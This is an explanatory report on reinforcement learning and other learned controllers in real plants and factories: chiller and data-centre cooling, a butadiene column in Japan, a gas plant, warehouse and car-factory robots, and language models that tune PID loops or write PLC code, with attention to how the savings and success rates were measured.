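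The building's control system checked the chosen action for safety and could change it before passing it on. If no candidate action had survived, or if BCOOLER had broken a limit by more than the tolerated amount, the plant automatically went back to Trane's rules, and an operator had to flip a switch to restore AI control. With the switch on, BCOOLER ran in closed-loop mode, because nobody approved its outputs one by one, although Luo and colleagues call them recommendations.

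The controller planned only three steps ahead, with no discounting, although the formula allows long-range planning. Choosing the number of chillers to run required planning much further ahead, because a chiller was not supposed to turn on and off more than once in two hours. The engineers gave up on learning for that decision and wrote rules instead.

### The test against Trane's rules

The two sites were a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers day by day for three months at each site, because in a simple before-and-after comparison, lower energy bills in a cool month could be mistaken for a saving. They discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's settings still affected the plant, and compared only hours with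 similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling.

The learned controller BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it kept within the comfort limits about as often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the larger saving was in the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the sites for the experiment, so Luo and colleagues expect a larger saving at an average plant. An owner could get part of that larger saving without AI, though, by tuning the rules.

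Some of the gain came from better balancing the power used by the cooling towers against the power used by the chillers. Cooling towers that work harder use more power but send colder water back to the chillers, which then need less. The best balance depends on the weather, the load and the number of machines running. Trane's rules kept the tower water at a fixed temperature setpoint, while BCOOLER varied the setpoint and on average set it lower.

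The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. On hot days the machines ran close to full capacity, so the controller had few options. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so savings over a full year could be smaller at a site in a hot climate. The savings at one site also grew during the test, perhaps because the networks had more data, the engineers fixed software faults, or autumn had arrived. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

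### What went wrong

The worst problem was in the training data. The engineers had almost a year of records from Trane's rules, but the rules always responded the same way to the same conditions, and many settings had hardly moved. A network trained on these records could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, and its prediction often stayed the same when the engineers changed an action in its input. Such a network is useless for control because the controller has to compare actions.

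The usual measure of accuracy did not reveal this, since the predictions were good. The engineers found it by testing what the network had learned about cause and effect. They knew, for example, that running two chillers when one would do wastes power. In the records, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kilowatts) and less at 800 tons. The engineers wrote a few dozen such checks and decided whether to install a new network mainly by its score on them, accepting some loss of ordinary accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of similar work, finds that researchers still seldom connect the accuracy of a prediction to the energy it saves.

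Some relationships were still missing, such as how the number of pumps affects total power. The engineers eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from operation under the old rules. This confirms the worry that a steady, well-run plant produces poor training data. The project had no simulator, so the controller had to experiment on the real plant.

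The next difficulty was that sensor readings drifted over months and then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. The chillers also lost efficiency as dirt and scale built up, and regained it when they were cleaned. Daily retraining helped with these changes, and once it produced a saving. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so a setpoint of 45°F gave water at 43°F, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set 47°F, which gave water at 45°F, the upper limit. An engineer who spotted the mismatch could have made the same correction or had the sensor repaired.

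Writing the limits took a great deal of work. The controller had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the measurements, and one limit was a formula of nested maximums and minimums over half a dozen quantities. Building managers could tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one beforehand. Because the controller learned how to act, people didn't have to write its control rules, but they still had to write its limits, and Polanyi's paradox applied there instead. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left no permitted action. The engineers also had to relax BCOOLER's limits when they noticed that the limits forbade something sensible that Trane's rules allowed.

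Luo and colleagues conclude that no standard reinforcement learning method would have worked without major changes, many of which required knowledge of cooling systems. They could not measure how much each change helped, because each comparison would have needed weeks of alternating operation. If every new building needs its own measurements, checks and limits, the cost of engineers' time could offset much of a 9 per cent saving.

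### Cooling results since then

At least one of the Trane experiment's two tests took place in 2021. The experiment followed a better-known 2016 report from Google, which said it had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40 per cent after following a neural network's recommendations. Critics objected that nobody outside Google had reviewed or reproduced that result, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The Trane experiment gave smaller figures, with a much clearer account of where they came from.

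The strongest newer result also comes from a data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a learned controller to run the air-cooling units of a large commercial site in closed loop. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut cooling energy by 14 to 21 per cent without breaking a safety or operating limit. Cooling typically takes 30 to 40 per cent of a large data centre's electricity, so the same saving across a whole site would cut its total use by about 4 to 8 per cent.

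"Offline" means the controller learned from existing records, without experimenting on live equipment during training. Zhan and colleagues faced the same obstacle as the Trane project, because their records came from conventional controllers that had kept conditions within a narrow range. They therefore built some physics into the network. They linked each temperature sensor to the cooling units near it, so that the network did not have to learn the room's layout. They also required its predictions forwards and backwards in time to be consistent with each other, as they are under the basic laws of physics. Restrictions like these rule out many wrong explanations that would fit a small set of data.

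They treated limits differently as well. BCOOLER discarded any candidate predicted to break one. Zhan and colleagues put the temperature limits inside the reward, which in simplified form is

reward = constant − b₁ × Σ (fan speed)³ − b₂ × Σ (valve opening) − b₃ × Σ ln(1 + exp(temperature − limit))

The fan term is cubed because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. Running a fan 10 per cent slower saves about 27 per cent of its power, which helps to explain how small adjustments can produce large savings. The last term penalises heat. It is almost zero for a sensor five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit, and about 3.05 three degrees above it. How strongly the controller avoids overheating depends on b₃, which a person has to choose. Luo and colleagues had considered similar penalties for their buildings but found it very hard to get anyone to put a figure on them.

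These are individual successes, and there is little wider evidence. For *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found 2,892 papers on using the two methods to heat and cool buildings. Of these, 104 (about 4 per cent) described tests in real buildings, and only 16 of those used reinforcement learning. The researchers judged that 71 per cent of the field demonstrations calculated savings in ways that could be unreliable. Among the rest, the average cost saving in commercial buildings, weighted towards longer tests, was 13 per cent for the two methods combined. Only 13 of the 104 field papers reported or discussed the cost of installing and maintaining the controller, and the industry has not widely adopted either method.

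Tests of building controllers often measure savings in too small a part of the building. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated five cold days in a building where an advanced controller ran a quarter of the floor area. Heating costs in that quarter fell from $10.17 to $8.34, a saving of 18 per cent. But the controller had saved money by letting its rooms cool down, and heat then leaked into them from the other rooms, where the bill rose by $1.21. The building as a whole saved 62 cents out of $40.66, or 1.5 per cent. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, 46 covered only part of a building, and none of these explicitly corrected for such leaks.

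The Trane test avoided most of these faults because it ran for months, compared the building with itself, and covered the whole chiller plant. Luo and colleagues may have left one gap, since they counted the energy used by the chiller plant but not by the fans that blow air through the building. Warmer chilled water saves power at the chillers, but it cools each cubic metre of air less, so the fans may have to move more air. The limits on water temperature would have kept this effect small, though nobody outside the project can tell how small.

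### A butadiene column in Japan

There are fewer cases from chemical plants, and the longest-running one is at Yokkaichi in Japan. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column. JSR owned the plant when the project began, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. By 2022 most of the process was automated, but operators still adjusted two valves at one column by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

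The operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level so that the product stayed pure, but this conflicted with their aim of saving steam by using as much waste heat as possible to heat the column. Rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature and disrupt both. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese company that supplied the plant's control system and the AI, states that neither PID control nor the usual model-based methods could handle this combination.

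The method was Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, an algorithm Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Its main advantage for a chemical plant is that it needs relatively few training trials. The trained system sets the valves directly, whereas BCOOLER chose setpoints for other controllers to follow. Yokogawa (2023) quotes Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the algorithm, as saying that the design of the reward is the key to the method and must draw closely on knowledge of the process. Yokogawa's announcements do not include the reward formula.

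The project began in August 2020 and moved towards closed-loop control in stages. Engineers first built a simulator of the plant and trained the AI on it. The AI could try bad actions in the simulator, such as flooding a column, and learn from them without causing harm. However, the AI also learns the simulator's errors. If the simulated column responds to a valve in five minutes and the real one takes ten, a policy that works in simulation may overreact in the plant.

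Engineers then used data from the real plant to check whether the AI's control was stable in past conditions and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, they fed it live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain the AI's behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they sent it back for more training. Past records show only what followed from the operators' settings, so they cannot show what would have happened if the AI had chosen different settings.

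In the third stage, the AI ran in advisory mode for six months. It recommended valve settings, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. If it made a recommendation every 15 minutes, as often as the operators had been adjusting the valves, they would have seen about 17,500 recommendations. For the first time, the engineers could watch the real column respond to the AI's choices, but only to those the operators accepted. The AI also had not yet had to recover from a bad choice of its own.

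Closed-loop control came last, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still in place. Operators could switch the AI off and go back to conventional operation. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days without anyone taking over and without any product outside its specification. The trial resumed after a scheduled shutdown and continued through a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The same model still worked after engineers made modifications during the shutdown. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, reported that it had been in use for more than four years without causing problems.

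The choice of task probably had a lot to do with this. Sakura said the company did not want to replace PID or model-based control where they already worked well. It looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action, had useful data and a clear goal, and offered a meaningful gain. Controlling two valves on one column is also a much smaller problem than handling the chiller plant's 12 actions, and the simulator provided the varied data that BCOOLER had been short of.

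### Several controllers at the Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm on a larger process. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Units of this kind use a solution of chemicals called amines to absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, then heat the solution with steam to drive out these acid gases so that the solution can be reused. Circulating more solution cleans the gas more thoroughly but takes more steam and pumping, so the sections of the unit affect one another.

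The engineers again trained the controllers on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions remained available. They introduced the AI in three phases, section by section, until it controlled the core of the process. According to Yokogawa's initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, ran more steadily, and needed far fewer manual interventions.

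These figures are much weaker evidence than the Trane results. Yokogawa described them as initial and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't give the length of the trial or the baseline for comparison. If the baseline was an earlier period, changes in the gas composition or the amount processed could account for some of the difference. The Fadhili trial does show that a large operator was willing to let several learned controllers act together on a core process.

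### What the savings are measured against

The most quoted figure from the butadiene column is a 40 per cent cut in steam and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the cut is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If the column used 100 tonnes of steam a day, 20 of them to maintain the level, a 40 per cent cut would save 8 tonnes, which is 8 per cent of the column's steam and a smaller share of the plant's. The actual proportion isn't public. Control Global's 2026 account repeats the 40 per cent without the footnote, so a reader could easily think it applies to all the column's steam.

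The comparison is also with manual control, which is easier to beat than a well-tuned automatic controller. An operator who visits a valve every 15 minutes has good reason to choose a setting that will still be safe if the next visit is late. Any automatic system that acts more often can run closer to the limit and use more of the waste heat. Some of the 40 per cent may therefore come from automation in general, and a modern MPC controller might have achieved part of it. The companies say that conventional methods could not do the job, but they have not published a trial that would let others check.

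Almost all other studies also lack this comparison. Of the 104 field papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, two tested both MPC and reinforcement learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that research on data-centre cooling has largely neglected classical optimisation, which suits systems with smooth physics and is easier to inspect. There is therefore fair evidence that learned controllers can beat fixed rules and manual adjustment, but very little on whether they beat the best programmed alternative.

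All the figures for Yokkaichi and Fadhili come from the companies involved. Yokogawa sells the AI and sponsored Control Global's article, which reports a talk at Yokogawa's own customer conference. This is a reason to discount the percentages, but less of a reason to doubt that the controller at Yokkaichi works, because ENEOS Materials pays for every bad batch and could have gone back to manual control at any time in the past four years. Its long use of the controller is better evidence than a percentage in a press release, though it can't show how the system would behave in a rare emergency.

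Luo and colleagues also had an interest in a good result, since DeepMind and Trane built and tested the system themselves. But they published their method, their difficulties and the conditions in which the savings shrank, so outsiders can judge the result. Even so, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The 2026 review of data-centre research likewise finds that evidence from real installations lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

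### Projects that ended

Microsoft once offered a general platform for this kind of work, Project Bonsai. It presented Bonsai as a service that let engineers with no background in AI break their expertise into steps, train a controller on those steps in simulation, and then use it on real industrial equipment. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (2023) relayed a report that the company had laid off the project's team of about 100 people. Greener's *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* reports that by later that year Microsoft had shut down Bonsai and was closing a related project, AirSim.

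Bonsai's closure suggests that a general platform is hard to turn into a business, possibly because the algorithm is only a small part of the work. In the Trane and ENEOS projects, most of the effort went into the simulator or the data, the limits, the reward and months of checking, and much of that has to be repeated at the next plant. The closure is not evidence that Bonsai's controllers failed, since a company can close a product for reasons unrelated to how well it works. It does show a risk for customers, because a controller that needs retraining as the plant changes depends on somebody continuing to support the tools.

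Failures at individual plants are harder to find. A company that tries a learned controller for three months and then goes back to its old methods has little reason to announce it, and its supplier has even less. The published cases therefore make success look more common than it is, and nobody can calculate from them by how much. Slow adoption is a rough sign that many trials disappoint or cost too much to repeat, but adoption of MPC in buildings has been just as slow, even though oil refineries have used it profitably for decades.

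## How learned robots handle objects that vary

A robot that handles parts has to bring its gripper to each one, and the part may be face down, under another part or made of something that bends. A controller on a distillation column does not have to find its valves because they are fixed in place. For most factory robots, engineers avoid the problem by having every part arrive in the same place. Since about 2023, developers have also been training robots to work out their own movements from camera images.

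### Replaying taught positions

An engineer teaches a conventional robot arm by moving it to each position it will need, such as above the part, at the part and over the machine it feeds, and storing the joint angles. The program then replays the positions in order. The arm can repeat them to within a fraction of a millimetre, but it does so whether or not the part is there. If a bracket lies 15 millimetres too far to the left, the gripper closes on its edge or misses it.

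A fixture is a frame or clamp that holds a part in a known position, so a robot can reach it by repeating the positions it was taught. For rigid, identical parts, a camera may be enough instead. A program measures how far the part has shifted and turned, then adjusts the taught positions to match. This doesn't work for a bag, a cable or a shirt, which has a different shape every time. Lu Peng, who directs final-assembly technology at the Chinese carmaker FAW, says in Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) that conventional robots usually suit only one situation because they rely on preset programs and fixed paths.

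### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that computes a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. It builds on networks already trained on web data to connect pictures with words. RT-2, an early example from 2023, learned from web data and robot recordings together and produced movements in the same form as text, according to *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026).

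*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent model from the American company Physical Intelligence. The researchers tested it on a stationary two-armed robot with one camera between the arms and one on each wrist. The model receives the three images, the current positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso".

The model first generates a short description of the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A separate part of the network, with 860 million weights, then computes a chunk, a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands with 50 steps per second. Each of the two arms has six joints and a gripper, so one second of movement takes 50 × 14 = 700 numbers. The arms carry out the movement, the cameras supply new images, and the model computes the next chunk.

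The network starts each chunk from random numbers and refines them into a smooth movement. This helps when a task can be done well in several ways. If half the people who demonstrated a task grasped a box by its left edge and half by its right, a network that averaged their movements would reach for the middle. Starting from random numbers lets the network settle on one edge or the other, although the same images may then lead to different movements.

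Unlike the cooling controller BCOOLER, vision-language-action models mostly go straight from image to movement without first predicting the results. *AWAM-0* (2026) says this limits their ability to predict physical consequences, keep track of a task or change the plan midway. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* adds that the rest of the system may have no information about how confident the model is or whether it has a way to recover. That makes it harder to decide when to stop a factory robot and call a person. Researchers are now building models that predict both the robot's actions and their results.

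Web data helps robots recognise objects more than it helps them move. *Magic-W0* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a robot that can recognise new things cannot automatically perform new physical motions. A model might recognise a type of screwdriver it had never handled but be unable to drive a screw with it.

### Learning from people and from failed attempts

Training starts with demonstrations, in which people steer robots by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. The π∗0.6 model learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and types of robot, and then from further demonstrations of the particular task. A robot that only copies demonstrations can at best match the people who gave them. A small error can also put it in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where its next error is likely to be larger.

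Amin and colleagues therefore let the robot try the task and trained it on the results. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every time step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty at the end. A second network learns to predict the total still to come, V, which for an attempt that will succeed is minus the number of steps left. The value of a movement, called its advantage, is

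advantage = rewards during the movement + V afterwards − V before

Suppose the second network predicts that a box needs 1,000 more steps, so V is −1,000. If a movement takes 50 steps and the prediction falls to 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the movement cut the predicted time by more than it used. If the cardboard slips during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. During training, the model receives each movement with a label, which is "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and "negative" if it doesn't. In use, engineers always give the model the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of movement that went well in training. Bad attempts are also useful in training because the model learns from them which movements belong under the "negative" label.

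During some attempts, an expert took over by remote control to correct mistakes. Amin and colleagues counted every correction as positive in training, assuming the expert was right. They acknowledge that even experts vary in quality and that corrections do little to improve subtler things such as speed.

In each round of practice at assembling cardboard boxes, the robot made 600 attempts alone and 360 with an expert ready to intervene. At up to ten minutes per attempt, a round could take 160 hours of robot time. After two rounds, the robot completed twice as many boxes per hour as before, and it managed both the folding and the labelling within the ten-minute limit about 90 per cent of the time. Most failures came from running out of time. In an easier test with a single orange T-shirt, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97 per cent under a strict rule about the collar.

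The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight to demonstrate endurance, while the boxes were for real packaging in a factory. In both cases, "learning from experience" took a lot of human work, because people judged the attempts, made the corrections and reset the task each time.

### Why 99 per cent is often not enough

Suppose an assembly job has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99 per cent of the time. The chance that all 20 go right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one job in five fails. To complete 99 per cent of jobs, the robot could fail no more than about once in 2,000 tries at each step.

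This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that any one of them ruins the job. A robot that detects a failure and tries again completes the job much more often. If the second try fixes nine failures out of ten, each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and the whole job 98 per cent. Recovery therefore raises the success rate as much as making every movement ten times more reliable would.

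For short, fast jobs, the problem is interruptions. At 500 cycles an hour, a 99 per cent success rate means five stops an hour. If a worker needs two minutes to clear each one, the robot stands still for ten minutes of every hour, and the worker can look after at most six robots. At 99.9 per cent, each robot stops once every two hours, and the limit rises to 60 robots. Faster work means more failures per hour at the same success rate. Gasgoo reports that a robot on a battery line for the Buick E7 takes about two seconds per unit. At 1,800 units an hour, even 99.9 per cent would mean nearly two failures an hour.

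Short demonstrations can't show this kind of reliability. A robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 tries without a mistake, so it could look perfect in a short video. To be reasonably sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 tries, a plant would need to see about 3,000 tries in a row without a failure.

### Stowing items at Amazon

Amazon has published the most complete figures from a working site. People stow items on its warehouse shelves more than 14 billion times a year. The shelves are fabric bookcases divided into crowded bins, with elastic bands across the front that hold the items in. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had stowed items on these shelves more than 500,000 times in a large warehouse.

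The stowing robot combines learned networks with movements that engineers designed, rather than using a vision-language-action model. The networks estimate from camera images how much space a bin has behind the bands across its opening, and how much more the robot could create by pushing the contents aside. Software then matches one of up to 32 waiting items with one of up to 52 bins and picks one of the designed movements. One machine pulls the bands open, a thin aluminium plank on the robot's hand pushes the contents aside, and small conveyor belts in the gripper feed the new item in. People do this with two hands and often use the new item to make room. The robot's special hardware avoids much of the contact between items that makes the job hard to predict.

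Human observers checked the outcome of the latest 100,000 attempts. The robot stowed the item correctly in 85.9 per cent of them. In 9.3 per cent it failed but kept hold of the item, which went back into the queue. The remaining 4.8 per cent were defects. Most of these were items that fell on the floor, and about one attempt in 400 caused damage. When there was already room in the bin, 91 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 67 per cent when the robot had to sweep the contents aside.

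In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 items an hour, against 243 for people working on the same floor. To reach 224 successes, the robots would make about 260 attempts an hour and drop about ten items. Hudson and colleagues treat these failures very differently from the 9.3 per cent of attempts that fail without dropping or damaging anything, because a failed try takes only seconds while a dropped or damaged item needs a person. They say expanding the system will require disproportionate effort on defects.

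A person also feeds every three robots, taking items out of containers one at a time, checking for damage and expired dates, and holding back those the robots can't handle, such as liquids. Each robot stows 224 items an hour, so three stow 672, nearly three times what one person stows by hand, but this doesn't count the work of picking up about 30 dropped items an hour. It may be better for now to have robots fill only the top rows. Hudson and colleagues estimate that human stowers would then work 4.5 per cent faster and no longer need step ladders.

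The learned part of the system gave a modest gain. In a separate test, the robot stowed 326 items an hour using a model trained to predict whether each stow would succeed, compared with 308 under a simpler rule. The model needed new training data whenever engineers changed the robot's movements.

### Humanoid robots in car plants

In 2025 two humanoid robots loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in a pilot that Assembly Magazine (2025) says lasted 11 months. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, an account by the robots' maker, Figure, says the robot took three parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture to within five millimetres. Conventional robots then welded them. BMW Group confirms that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours.

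This was real production, and a long run for a humanoid, but the robots' reliability is unclear. Figure lists a required cycle time of 84 seconds and targets of over 99 per cent correct placement and no human interventions per shift, but doesn't report what the robots achieved. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, which would take 700 hours at the required speed. The other 550 hours may have been spent on waiting for the line, slower cycles or testing. Figure does say that the forearm broke down most often.

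BMW has since moved on to a harder task with the next model, Figure 03. According to Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the robot will take unsorted parts from large containers and put them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. This task involves more variation than loading the same three panels.

The Chinese company Xiaomi has published success rates for humanoid robots in its own car plant. In a three-hour trial reported by Robotics and Automation News (2026), the robots took nuts from an automatic feeder and placed them in a fixture, where the station tightened them. They succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time and kept to the line's 76-second cycle. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) notes that Xiaomi called this supervised trial an internship. Four months later the rate was 98 per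 cent, one percentage point below human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Two newer tasks, sorting console panels and folding parts bins, had reached 90 per cent.

The one-point difference means that the robots failed twice as often as people. If the rates apply to each cycle, a station with 47 cycles an hour had between four and five failures an hour in March and about one in July, compared with one every two hours for a worker. The robots improved quickly, and one failure an hour may be tolerable if a worker is nearby. They also have some ability to recover. Xin Wenhui (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that when a part will not go in, the robot senses the resistance, adjusts its posture and tries again.

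Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Xiaomi announced its first eight-hour humanoid shift at a car factory. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) relays doubts about how much autonomy the video shows. Xiaomi makes both the robots and the cars, so no outside customer has vouched for the figures. Xin reports that Elon Musk conceded in January that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could not yet do useful production work in a factory. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) cites experts who doubt that humanoids will bring the efficiency their makers promise.

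### Who steps in when the robot fails

Some robots already do commercial work with a person on call. In a post by Physical Intelligence (2026), the robot company Ultra describes packing customer orders in warehouses with the π0.6 model, a close relative of π∗0.6. One robot worked a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. When the model gets stuck, a remote team completes the order, and the recording of their work becomes training data for the next version.

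If autonomy here means a share of time, as it does in the same post's figures for a laundry-folding robot, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One helper might then look after ten such robots, though two or more would need help at once about 5 per cent of the time, and all but one of those would have to wait. Whether this saves much labour depends on how many robots each helper can serve, which can't be worked out from Ultra's autonomy figure alone.

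Remote helpers can deal with a grasp that keeps missing or a bag that won't open, because the robot's own arms can fix these problems. They can't do much about a broken forearm, a jammed conveyor or a box of screws spilled under the machine. Workers on the floor handle those, and they also refill the containers and check suspect parts. A plant that buys learned robots therefore still needs somebody within walking distance, and that person's time is part of the cost.

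### When a fixture costs less

A plant can compare a learned robot with a conventional one by working out what the stops cost. If the robot that makes five two-minute stops an hour runs 4,000 hours a year, its stops take 667 hours of a worker's time, or £20,000 at £30 an hour. If a conventional robot with a feeder and a fixture would cost £40,000 more to install but hardly ever stop, it would pay back the difference in two years. A plant that will make the same bracket for eight years should buy the conventional system.

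If the bracket changes every year and each change requires £40,000 of new tooling, the learned robot is cheaper as long as retraining it costs less than £20,000 each time. Cang Yu, a vice-president of the robot maker Galaxy General, argues similarly in Gasgoo's July article that battery packs of the same specification can differ between carmakers in details such as where the label goes, and that a new model may arrive before a company has earned back the cost of refitting the line. His company sells the alternative to refitting, but his reasoning is sound wherever products change that often.

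Stations also usually combine learned and programmed control. At Xiaomi, a feeder presents the nuts and a machine tightens them. At BMW, a fixture holds the panels and a conventional robot welds them. In both cases, the humanoid only carries parts between two pieces of conventional automation, and a longer feeder might do that for less money.

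## How programmed limits and learned control are combined

Learned and programmed control can be combined in a single piece of equipment as well as across a production line. In some designs, AI helps create a conventional controller but does not run the plant. In others, a learned controller runs the plant, and programmed layers can restrict or replace its commands.

### Using a learned controller to find settings

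Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried the first approach at Liveline Technologies, an American company that develops AI for manufacturing. They used a simulation that Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, had built to be as hard to control as a gas or wind turbine, with delays, noise and hidden variables. Its three adjustable settings are velocity, gain and shift. In the Liveline experiment, velocity had to rise from 50 to 70 and stay there, while gain and shift affected energy use and wear.

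The benchmark's original reward counted only costs, so a controller could score well by doing nothing. Gu and colleagues replaced it with

reward = −[((70 − velocity) / 10)² + 0.005 × energy use + 0.005 × wear]

and added up the reward over 200 steps to get the return. Every return is negative, and a better controller has one closer to zero.

Researchers trained three reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3, DDPG and SAC, from scratch 50 times each. Each TD3 or DDPG run either solved the task or failed outright, depending on the random numbers used at the start and during training. SAC's results varied widely. One failed TD3 run drove velocity to 100 and left it there.

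An ordinary PID controller that adjusted only velocity scored −291.56. The best TD3 run, which lowered gain and raised shift as much as possible, scored −204.92. The researchers then returned velocity to a retuned PID controller and fixed the other two actions at the values TD3 had found, which scored −203.46. Each score comes from a single noisy episode, so the last two are effectively equal. The retuned controller therefore kept all of TD3's improvement, a 30 per cent smaller penalty than the ordinary PID, without relying on a network whose training might have failed.

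A simple search would probably have found the same settings. In the benchmark, each action changes a setting by a limited amount, and each setting stays between 0 and 100. Lowering gain at every step takes it to 0 within 10 steps, and raising shift at every step takes it to 100 within 18. TD3 therefore found minimum gain and maximum shift, one of only four combinations of extremes. Gu and colleagues tuned each PID controller by testing 100 pairs of constants. Testing that many for each of the four combinations would take 80,000 simulated steps. The 50 TD3 runs took 1.75 million steps, although a single lucky run needed only 35,000.

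A wider search might even have done better. Hein and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the best constant value of shift is near the middle of its range, about 58 when the external load is 70, and so that moving shift back and forth beats any constant. Gu and colleagues changed the reward, so the best settings may have changed too. But they did not search over gain and shift for their ordinary PID controller, so the experiment is better evidence for running the plant with a simple controller than for finding its settings with reinforcement learning.

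When a controller has only a few constants, engineers can search for good settings more efficiently with Bayesian optimisation. This method tries some settings, fits a statistical model that estimates how well the others would work and how uncertain each estimate is, and uses the model to pick the next trial. According to Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, it needs so few trials that engineers can run them on the real equipment. *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026) combines Bayesian optimisation with a language model. The language model chose which valve or heater should control which measurement in a simulated tank and wrote the control program, which ran without manual changes. Bayesian optimisation then tuned the constants.

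### Language models that tune controllers

A language model can also propose the constants itself. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 processes with badly tuned PID controllers. They gave a language model a description of how each process responded, such as how far it overshot the setpoint. The model proposed new constants, which they tested in simulation. If the process overshot by 15 per cent or more, did not settle, or ended 1 per cent or more away from the setpoint, the model received the result and tried again, up to eight times in all.

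DeepSeek-V4-Flash found acceptable gains for 75 of the 100 simpler processes and 79 of the 100 more complex ones. Qwen3.7-Plus found them for 89 and 77. Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a plant to run on its own computer, found them for only 13 and 18, and in 25 of those 31 successes it had copied the gains from an example in its instructions. After it was trained on 40,000 simulated cases and then with reinforcement learning, its first proposal was acceptable 94 per cent of the time.

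In all four sample cases that Shou and colleagues report in detail, a textbook rule that calculates the gains from a process model had a lower accumulated error than either large language model. In one case the errors were 215 for the rule, 237 for DeepSeek and 402 for Qwen. The simulation gave the rule an advantage by supplying an exact process model, which an engineer in a real plant would have to estimate from a step test. Still, a plant with a reasonable model of a loop has little need for a language model to tune that loop.

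The same paper cites a study in which a language model failed to regulate a water tank when it operated the process directly. When the model only adjusted a PID controller's gains, the tank responded better in normal conditions, but the adjustments became erratic when a sensor drifted.

### Language models that write PLC code

A PLC program can be wrong in far more ways than a PID controller, which has only three numbers to set. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 301 small programming tasks, using four methods of generating the code. Of the 9,632 results, 84 per cent compiled, meaning standard software could turn them into a runnable program, but only 72 per cent gave the right outputs in every PLC cycle. Without extra help, the models passed 87 per cent of the tasks whose correct program had 20 lines or fewer, but 49 per cent of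 those with more than 80.

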